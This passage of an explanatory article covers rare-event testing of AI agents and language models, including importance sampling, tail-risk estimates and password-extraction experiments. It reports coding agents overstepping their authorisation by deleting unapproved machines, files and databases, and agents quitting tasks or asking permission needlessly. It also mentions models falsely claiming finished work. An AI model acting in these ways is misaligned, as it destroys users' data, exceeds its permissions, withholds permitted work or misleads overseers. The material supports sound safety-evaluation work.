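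| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet must already have been able to recognise many of the risks, since a few lines of text were enough to make it stop, but its threshold for stopping had been too high. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, either because it did not recognise the risks or because it did not follow the rule. More hazards in training might help a model like Llama, whereas a clearer instruction accounted for much of Claude's improvement. GPT-5 began with the highest scores on both measures and seldom quit, so its safety came less from stopping than from handling the tasks well.

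An agent that abandoned 72% of its tasks may have remained almost as helpful partly because it would have handled many of them badly anyway. The scoring may also have contributed. Plaut found that ToolEmu's original instructions for judging helpfulness were largely about whether the agent had completed the task *safely*, and he removed those parts for his own study. If Bonagiri and colleagues used the original version, quitting tasks that the agent would have completed unsafely would have lowered its helpfulness score little.

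The benchmark can't measure how the rule would affect routine work. Its designers built every task around a possible risk, and Bonagiri and colleagues ran it in a mode that makes trouble more likely, so nearly every test case was a hazard. An agent that quit 72% of these tasks could quit almost none of its ordinary tasks, or a great many, and still get the same score.

ToolEmu's lack of routine tasks also limits what it can show about hazard frequency. Bonagiri and colleagues changed only the prompt, and Plaut changed the goal and order of training, so neither study varied the share of risky tasks between conditions. A direct test would mix risky tasks with routine ones, with risky tasks making up, say, 1%, 10% or 50% of the total, while keeping the number of tasks and the quality of the example answers the same. It would then count missed hazards and false alarms separately on new tasks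 of both kinds. Kim and Kim's experiments suggest also varying how the careful answers begin, because if they all began with the same phrase, the agent might learn when to use the phrase instead of when to be careful.

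## Rare-event estimation: testing a policy on hazards without retraining it

A benchmark like ToolEmu, made almost entirely of hazards, doesn't show how often an agent would fail in real use. Testers can estimate that rate with *importance-sampled evaluation* if they know how common each hazard naturally is. They run the finished policy mostly on hazards and reweight the results to match those natural frequencies. This takes far fewer trials than testing on ordinary situations, but the estimate can miss failures that the testers didn't think to look for.

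### How many trials ordinary testing needs

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need this probability to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million. Even a policy that fails only once in ten million trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million. If engineers retrain the policy, they have to start the count again.

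Measuring a policy's failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. If the policy fails with probability p in each trial, n trials will produce about np failures, give or take about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million trials for a policy that fails once in a million.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that thinks one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying, the company would have to drive it 300 million miles without it causing an accident.

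### The importance-sampled estimator

Let P(x) be the natural probability of situation x, and f(x) the probability that the policy fails in it. The natural failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

Now suppose the testers draw situations from a different distribution, Q. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

This is an average over situations drawn from Q, in which each result has the importance weight w = P(x)/Q(x). The testers can therefore estimate p from n trials as

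p̂ = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ) ÷ n

where C is 1 if the policy failed in that trial and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every situation in which the policy could naturally fail. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) × [Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) − p²]

Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). If two situations are equally common and the policy fails in 1% of trials in one and 0.01% in the other, the first should get ten times as many trials. The testers don't know f(x), so they have to predict it. A poor prediction makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as it never predicts a zero chance of failure where the policy can fail.

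In training, importance weights can lose their effect when a large network fits every example. That can't happen here, because the testers apply the weights to the results after the policy has acted.

### A worked example

Suppose hazards occur once in 10,000 situations, and a policy fails in 1% of those hazards and nowhere else. Its natural failure rate is then one in a million. The table shows what it takes to measure that rate with a relative error of 10%.

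| | Natural trials | Trials on hazards only |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 100 million | 9,900 |
| Hazards among them | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Expected failures | 100 | 99 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/10,000 |

The two tests contain about the same number of hazards and failures. The natural test also includes almost 100 million situations in which the policy never fails.

The second estimate is only as accurate as the hazard rate it uses. If hazards really occur once in 5,000 situations, the estimate will be half the true failure rate. Measuring the hazard rate to within 10% takes about a million recorded situations, but it doesn't require running the policy in them, and the same recordings can be reused for later policies.

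Suppose the listed hazards cause failures at a rate of one in a million, and situations missing from the testers' list cause as many failures overall. The true failure rate is then two in a million, but a test on the listed hazards still gives an estimate of one in a million. Running more of the same trials reduces the random error in that estimate but doesn't account for the missing situations.

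A common safeguard is to draw some of the test situations from the natural distribution. Suppose the testers run 20,000 trials, half on listed hazards and half on natural situations. Every situation can now come up, so the estimate is right on average. But the natural half has only about a 1% chance of including an unlisted failure. The other 99% of the time, the estimate stays near half the true value. When an unlisted failure does occur, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 50 times the true value. To show that unlisted failures occur less than once in a million situations, the testers would again need about 3 million natural trials. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of trials needed only for hazards that somebody can identify.

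### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict how likely an agent was to fail from its starting conditions, instead of listing hazards by hand. Such a network needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. One of their agents failed about once in 110,000 episodes, and its entire training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes.

They therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. They also told the predictor how far training had progressed, so it could learn how the risks changed. This works if weaker versions fail in roughly the same situations as the final one. The predictor doesn't have to get the level of risk right, because multiplying all its predictions by ten would lead to the same choice of tests.

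The researchers tested this in two simulated environments. In one, a car drove round a randomly generated racetrack, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid body started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled situations at their natural frequency, kept each with probability √f, where f is the predicted risk, and weighted its result in proportion to 1/√f.

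| Task | Episodes, ordinary testing | Episodes, with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. For the failure rate, the target was an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. The researchers determined the true rates separately, using 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones.

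The gains are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover all the important ways of failing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models.

The predictor also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. After 500,000 ordinary test episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Testing with the predictor led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing. Reliability didn't improve steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor strategy.

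If the final agent fails in a way that its weaker versions didn't, the predictor may assign a very low risk to the situations that cause this failure, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary tests, and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it can't reveal a new kind of failure that is too rare for ordinary tests to find.

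Their method chooses only how an episode starts, but danger often develops later. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, adjusted the environment's behaviour at every step and weighted each step to compensate. In a grid where the agent had to avoid moving lava, failures occurred in about one episode in 250. This method converged on the correct failure rate after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. Because an agent may also fail in several unrelated ways, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, combined several sampling distributions so that the tests would be less likely to concentrate on one kind of failure.

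### Rare failures of language models

Whether a language model fails depends on the request and on chance, because the model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution. Testers can apply importance sampling to either the requests or the word choices.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often models fail at school arithmetic problems. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions, and for one model and problem, 82% of them involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers first sampled all versions equally, then repeatedly shifted towards the values that had led to failures, while keeping some of the original distribution in the mix to stop the importance weights from growing too large. In the best case,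 this needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. Two models that both scored above 99.9% on the same problem had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4. However, the method can only shift towards failures already found, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied how a model's answers to the same request vary by chance. They used 313 harmful requests. When the models always picked the most probable word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to every request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of requests with Llama and 63.9% with Qwen. Testing one answer per request would have made the two models look equally safe.

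To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, they sampled from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. A second model judged each answer, and the importance weight was

probability of the answer under the original model ÷ probability under the copy

Testers use a copy of the model only to sample answers, and the model under test doesn't change. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the original and one in a hundred under the copy, it counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. A language model provides the exact probability of any answer, whereas testers of driverless cars have to estimate how common a situation is.

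Angell and colleagues compared their importance sampling results with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. Importance sampling gave similar figures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that probability, though, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison figure is very uncertain. The researchers also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far below one in a million, too low for this comparison to check.

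Rewording a request could greatly change the risk. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the riskiest paraphrase. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use, which also depends on how people phrase their requests. Using 30% of the requests and paraphrases, the researchers could predict the worst risk among the other 70% fairly well. But they split the set at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests, which makes the test easier than predicting the risk of entirely new ones.

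The judge's mistakes can also greatly inflate the estimate when failures are very rare. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers and the model's true failure rate is one in a million, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. More samples don't help, because the weighting reproduces the rate at which the judge flags the original model's answers, including the safe ones it flags by mistake.

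### Estimating probabilities of one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, extends this approach to much rarer events and tests it against reliable reference values. It also explains what makes a modified copy useful. Let r be the share of the copy's answers that contain the event, and let D measure how unevenly the copy has amplified the different ways in which the event can happen. With N samples,

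(relative error)² = [(1 − r)/r + D/r] ÷ N

The first term is large when the copy seldom produces the event, and the second is large when the copy overproduces some versions of the event and underproduces others. The same formula applies to the hazard test in the worked example. The policy failed in 1% of the trials and all failures had the same weight, so r is 0.01, D is 0, and a relative error of 10% requires 9,900 trials.

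Suppose an event can happen in two ways, both equally likely under the original model, and the copy produces the event in half its answers. If the copy amplifies both ways equally, 100 samples give a relative error of 10%. If it produces the first way 99 times as often as the second, D is about 24, and the same precision takes almost 5,000 samples. Testers might not notice, because a batch of 100 samples has a 61% chance of containing no example of the second way. All the observed weights then look normal, and the estimate is about half the true probability. Yang and colleagues warn that their checks on the weights can't rule this out.

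The method trains a copy of the original model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty grows when the observed weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are even enough. The copy then supplies fresh samples for the estimate.

Testing the method required events whose true probability could be established. Ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs to measure a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10%. The researchers mostly used a harmless event, the appearance of a particular rare word in the model's text. At every step the model assigns that word a probability, even if it then picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears and averaging the sums over many texts gives the chance that it appears at all, which served as the reference value. For the rarest events, the standard error of that value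 was around 1%.

They tested 319 events across two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For single words with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training of the copy. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 Small, where the goal was for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability.

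| Event | Natural probability | Reduction in samples | Reduction in total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word in a 50-token text | 1 to 10 in 100 million | about 84,000-fold | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 196-fold | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 1 in 390 | 12-fold | None (about 60 times slower) |

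The three-word events used texts of ten tokens (words or parts of words). Training a copy is worthwhile only when the event is rare enough. It also helped less when the event could happen in more ways, such as when three words could appear in any order, and real failures can usually happen in many ways.

The estimates are accurate only to about an order of magnitude. For words rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples from the trained copy fall within a factor of about 15 of the true value. That is enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to tell whether a new version of a model is twice as safe.

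Using rare words also gave the method an unusually good training signal, because the copy could learn directly from the probability of the target word. No such probability is available for whether an agent will delete important data. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, as the training signal instead, while still counting only real failures in the estimate.

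*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training a copy of the model. The method starts many answers from the original model and pauses them at intervals. Partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event get more continuations, and the others get fewer. If a partial answer with a weight of 1/100 splits into ten, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average even if the method is bad at picking which partial answers will end in the event. Testers can also reuse the samples if they change their definition of a failure, whereas a copy trained for the old definition might rarely produce the new kind of failure.

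### Forecasting failures instead of causing them

Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common during the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that this could itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. They study a forecasting method from earlier work that doesn't need any failures. Each test input gets a risk score that measures how close the model came to failing. If S(τ) is the share of inputs that score above τ, the method assumes that among the highest scores

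log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

and extends this line to rarer inputs. For example, if one input in 100 scores above 4 and one in 1,000 scores above 5, the forecast is that one in a million will score above 8.

The forecast fails if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They based each prompt's score on the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the highest scores in a larger set of prompts exceeded the forecast. The unlisted hazards in the worked example caused the same kind of error.

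The proposed remedy is to retrain the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually effective at extracting it, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Retraining cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training only to reduce leaks. In a grid where about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, retraining cut the error 14-fold, but ordinary training for higher reward cut it 15-fold.

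A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. In a version of the password experiment without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by ignoring any part of the training signal that would raise a risk score. They warn that training against a score can make it a worse measure of safety. Their score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. When they checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model, the original had leaked the password in 388 of them and the retrained model in none.

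This method needs many examples of the rare inputs during training, though the later test sets don't have to include them. It also changes the model, so it trains it on hazards as well as measuring them.

### Training on hazards and testing on them

Oversampling in training and importance-sampled evaluation both make hazards more common than they naturally are, but for different purposes.

| | Oversampling in training | Importance-sampled evaluation |
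|---|---|---|
| Effect on the policy | Changes it, and can make it too cautious | None |
| Importance weights | Optional, and may lose their effect in a large network | Essential, and always effective |
| Too many hazards | Can make routine behaviour worse | Leaves too few trials for ordinary situations |
| A kind of hazard is missing | The policy gets no practice with it | The estimated failure rate is too low |
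| What engineers get | A new policy with an unknown failure rate | The failure rate of the old policy, with nothing repaired |

A test on hazards also can't detect excessive caution, because a false alarm can only happen when there is no hazard. But false alarms are usually common enough to measure with ordinary testing. If a policy stops needlessly in 1% of harmless situations, testing it in 9,900 harmless situations is enough to measure that rate to within 10%. In the worked example, testers could therefore measure both missed hazards and false alarms in about 20,000 trials.

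Engineers can use the same hazard generator for training and testing, but they should test the policy on new hazards. Suppose the policy in the worked example fails in 99 of 9,900 hazards, engineers train it on those 99, and it then passes all 9,900 in a second run. If the hazards had been new to the policy, this result would put its natural failure rate below about three in 100 million, with 95% confidence. But if the policy has mostly memorised the 99 cases, it may still fail in 0.9% of new hazards, which is a natural failure rate of 90 in 100 million.

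Uesato and colleagues found a real case of this. Training on tracks with sharper turns than the natural ones had cut their simulated cars' failure rate about 20-fold. They then looked for failures by replaying the tracks on which the cars had crashed during training. Fewer than 20 of these tracks could occur naturally, and the cars now got round all of them, but they still crashed about once in 1,000 episodes on natural tracks. With the humanoid, replaying old failures was often much quicker than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the five agents.

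Drawing new hazards from the same generator prevents the policy from passing by memory, but kinds of hazard that the generator can't produce will be missing from both training and testing. Suppose again that unlisted situations cause as many failures as listed ones, and that training on listed hazards cuts their failures from one in a million to one in ten million without changing the unlisted ones. The estimated failure rate falls tenfold, but the true rate falls only from 2 in a million to 1.1 in a million, so the estimate goes from half the true rate to one eleventh of it. The better the training works on hazards that the generator can produce, the more misleading a test with the same generator becomes.

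Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping whole kinds of hazard out of training and using them only for testing, or by testing on hazards from a different generator, as Xie and colleagues did with their driving models. A second generator may miss some of the same hazards as the first, particularly if the same people designed both, so testers also need hazards recorded in real use.

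## Observations of deployed coding agents and driverless cars

Companies don't publish the training hazard rates of the agents they deploy, so a failure in use can fit the theory without showing that hazard frequency caused it. OpenAI's coding agents are the closest to an exception, because the company has described one hazard it added to their training and published scores from a related test.

### A simulated user who edits the same files

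Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changes files and runs commands in the cloud or on the user's computer, where the user may be editing the same files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which describes that model's abilities and safety tests, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. Such actions delete or corrupt data, for example by resetting a project to an earlier version.

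OpenAI did not explain why this happened, but a gap in training is a plausible cause. If the agent is the only one changing files during training, an unexpected change is probably its own mistake, and undoing it is a good habit. In real use, someone else may have made the change, and undoing it could erase an hour of their work.

OpenAI responded by adding the hazard to training. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes, with a perfect score of 1.

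| Model | Avoidance score | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Earliest model in the comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Newer model |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Simulated user, updated base model, training on tasks too long for the model to read at once |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Simulated user, newer base model, further work on long tasks and on Windows |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Simulated user, newer model, extra instructions to clarify conflicting edits with the user |

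The first four scores appear in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the last model's training and its extra instructions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives that model's score in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

Training with the simulated user can't explain all of the 22-point rise in scores. The scores had already risen 4 points before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model in the table for which OpenAI reported this training. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and gained only one more point. The largest jump, 12 points, coincided with the new instructions. Bonagiri and colleagues found that instructions can change an agent's caution without any training. OpenAI has not published the share of training episodes that included conflicting edits, so the scores can't show how much the frequency of those edits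 mattered.

Mowshowitz points out that a score of 88% means the model still fails to avoid destruction in 12% of cases. This rate applies when a test deliberately creates a conflict. If conflicts occurred in one real task in 1,000, the same model would destroy a user's edits in about one task in 8,300. The score also doesn't distinguish skill from timidity, because an agent that never touched a file would get a perfect score.

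### What OpenAI measured before releasing GPT-5.6

OpenAI addressed the second problem when it released the GPT-5.6 family, whose largest model is Sol, on July 9, 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a second score, the share of runs in which the model both preserved the user's data and completed the task correctly. Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, both scored 0.44 on this measure. On avoidance alone, Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88.

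Sol and GPT-5.5 have the same combined score, which doesn't reflect the shift towards boldness in Sol. Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. When they preserved the data, Sol got the task right 53% of the time and GPT-5.5 50%. The combined score counts an unfinished task and a destroyed file as equally bad. If destroying data were 1,000 times as bad as failing to finish, Sol's average loss would be about 40% higher than GPT-5.5's.

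The models' instructions had also changed. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to be careful about overwriting, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work more independently, without that prompting. Sol's 0.83 is still higher than GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.76, so training may have replaced some of the effect of the instructions, though Sol is also a much newer model.

A separate test measured whether models ask for confirmation when they operate a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for a general category, all within 0.02 of GPT-5.5's scores. OpenAI supplies the rules on when to ask in the model's instructions, so high scores show that Sol could follow such rules, but not that it would recognise a risky command on its own. OpenAI has also built a test for the opposite fault, where an agent asks for permission when nothing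 prevents it from continuing the task. OpenAI uses this test to study whether a monitor can detect the behaviour, and the card doesn't report how often needless questions occur.

The card also reports a *deployment simulation*, which estimates before release how a new model will behave in real use. For ordinary chats, OpenAI randomly sampled past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow this use of their data. It had Sol write a new final reply to each, and automatic graders counted the bad replies. Hazards appear in such a sample at roughly their natural rate, so the results need no importance weights. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with its actual behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

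A coding agent is harder to simulate because its commands change the files it works on. OpenAI had another model imitate the agent's tool responses, using a copy of the code as it stood in the original session. When a judge had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

These simulations, based on work done inside OpenAI, predicted the problem in general terms. Sol took more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed a similar increase, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

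In one internal case, a user authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it ran the cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. OpenAI traced such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. OpenAI also suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible, and advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks.

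OpenAI warned that these results were a weaker guide to outside use, where the tasks are different. Like any test in which hazards appear at their natural rate, deployment simulation can detect a general tendency to overstep but will usually miss a particular rare accident.

### The file deletions of July 2026

Such an accident happened the day after the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Matt Shumer, a technology investor, was running Sol in a highly autonomous mode on a cleanup task. A helper agent reviewing the work got a file path wrong and deleted most of the files in his home directory before he could stop it. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol had run "destructive integration tests" without being asked.

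Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, described how the model usually came to delete a user's home directory, in a statement that the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The user had turned on full access, with no sandbox to restrict which files the agent could change and no automatic review, which is meant to block risky commands. The model then tried to point $HOME, the variable that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory by mistake.

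Sottiaux did not explain the mistake in more detail, but it is easy to make. A change to $HOME normally applies only within one command session. If the agent changes $HOME in one session and runs the delete command in another, $HOME in the second session still points to the user's own files.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare, but their rate can't be calculated from "a handful" of reports without the number of sessions. If Sol made the mistake once in a million sessions on average, it would have had about a 10% chance of making it at least once in a test of 100,000 sessions, and a 63% chance in the first million sessions after release.

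Vaughan notes that none of the reported deletions happened inside the sandbox or with approvals switched on. Sol may have made the same mistake there without it being reported, since a sandbox that protects the home directory would block the deletion and return an error. The reports are therefore good evidence that the sandbox limits damage, but we can't tell from them whether Sol was more careful inside it.

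Some users turn off an agent's sandbox because it gets in their way. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who lost about 240 gigabytes of data said he had given the agent full access because it couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. When a safeguard blocks too many harmless actions, people may remove it, leaving only the agent's own caution to prevent damage.

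### A missing hazard or an ordinary mistake?

The home-directory deletions look most like an ordinary mistake that wide permissions made destructive. Sol apparently did not knowingly accept a risk. Pointing $HOME at a temporary folder is a kind of precaution, since it keeps a task away from the user's real settings. If Sol took the folder to be temporary, it had no reason to treat deleting it as dangerous.

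Permissions also determine whether a situation is hazardous. An agent with full access can destroy the home directory with one wrong file path, but it cannot do so in a sandbox that blocks changes to that directory. A user who switches to full access therefore raises the natural hazard rate, even though the model and the task stay the same.

Still, a more cautious agent would have checked the path first. Suppose losing a home directory is 100,000 times as bad as having to check the path. By the rule for the stopping threshold, the agent should check whenever the chance of a wrong path is above 1 in 100,000. Even a very reliable agent would then check the path before most large deletions.

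Training may have given Sol little reason to learn this. If it practised in disposable containers, temporary computers that engineers discard after each episode, then it could have run the dangerous command often without destroying anything of value. The one hazard of this kind that OpenAI has described in detail, conflicting edits by a user, differs from a wrong path. Careful behaviour also carried over poorly to new situations in the Bosch planner and in the agents that Slutzky and colleagues trained. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI has not published a list of the hazards in Sol's training.

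Similar accidents with other models suggest that the problem is not limited to Sol. Notebookcheck describes an assistant, reportedly GPT-5.3-Codex, that was supposed to delete temporary Python folders. It used the wrong character to escape quotation marks, Windows read a stray backslash as the root of the drive, and the command wiped the whole drive. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 0.88 at preserving users' edits. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Anthropic's Claude Code added the symbol for the home directory to the end of an otherwise harmless list of folders to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a Claude model deleted another developer's home directory in August 2026. In all three cases, the model was wrong about what a command would delete, which a test based on conflicting edits would not detect.

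The incidents with the virtual machines and the production database are better evidence of too little caution. In the virtual machine incident, Sol had detected that the names didn't match and went ahead without confirmation. A shortage of such situations in training could explain that, but so could a reward for finishing tasks or the removal of the cautious prompting. OpenAI changed several of these factors between models, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

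### After the fixes

OpenAI first changed the agent's instructions, steered users towards safer permission settings and added safeguards, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. By August, Codex was verifying the target of every deletion command, and users could no longer switch on full access by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). A Daily News summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as $HOME and used further reinforcement learning to train the models against destructive behaviour.

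Only the last of these measures changes what the model has learned. The target check works however rarely the hazard appeared in training, so it is a sensible defence against very rare errors. But with the check in place, fewer user reports would not show that the model itself had become more careful.

Tests of the next model suggest some improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI also continued to simulate deployment on its internal Codex traffic. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects automatic review and warnings.

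Coding agents still take destructive actions. In November 2026 a user called lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that GPT-6 Sol had done over $10,000 of damage after being asked to restart a machine. This is one unverified complaint about a newer and different model, so it can't be used to estimate how often such damage happens. A check on deletion targets might not have prevented it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, since replaced by newer versions, still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions".

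### A closed freeway and dark traffic lights

Waymo's driverless cars have made both kinds of error within a year. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* that several cars had entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction. One had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

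These were missed hazards, because the cars drove on as if the road were open. Too few closures in training could produce this behaviour, since a planner that has often passed stopped vehicles but rarely met a police roadblock might treat the roadblock as another obstacle to drive around. An outdated map or a faulty hand-written rule could also be the cause. The pause removes the danger at once, but while it lasts the fleet gains no driverless experience of freeway closures, so Waymo has to get its examples from simulation or supervised driving.

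The opposite error occurred in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published that month, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

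Cars wait longer for help when hundreds of them ask at once. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 5 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request takes 30 minutes to reach the front. This delay sharply raises c, the penalty for stopping in the rule for the stopping threshold, so a car should accept more risk before it stops to ask during a blackout than it would at an isolated broken light.

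Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. The excess caution therefore came at least partly from a procedure people designed, so training on more dark traffic signals would not necessarily have prevented the backlog.

Neither incident appears in Waymo's crash record. *Fortune* cites the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A stalled car is not an injury crash, and the freeway incidents happened after June and hurt nobody. The record also covers too few miles to compare fatal crashes precisely, since human drivers would have only about three in 270 million miles at the rate Liu and Feng give.

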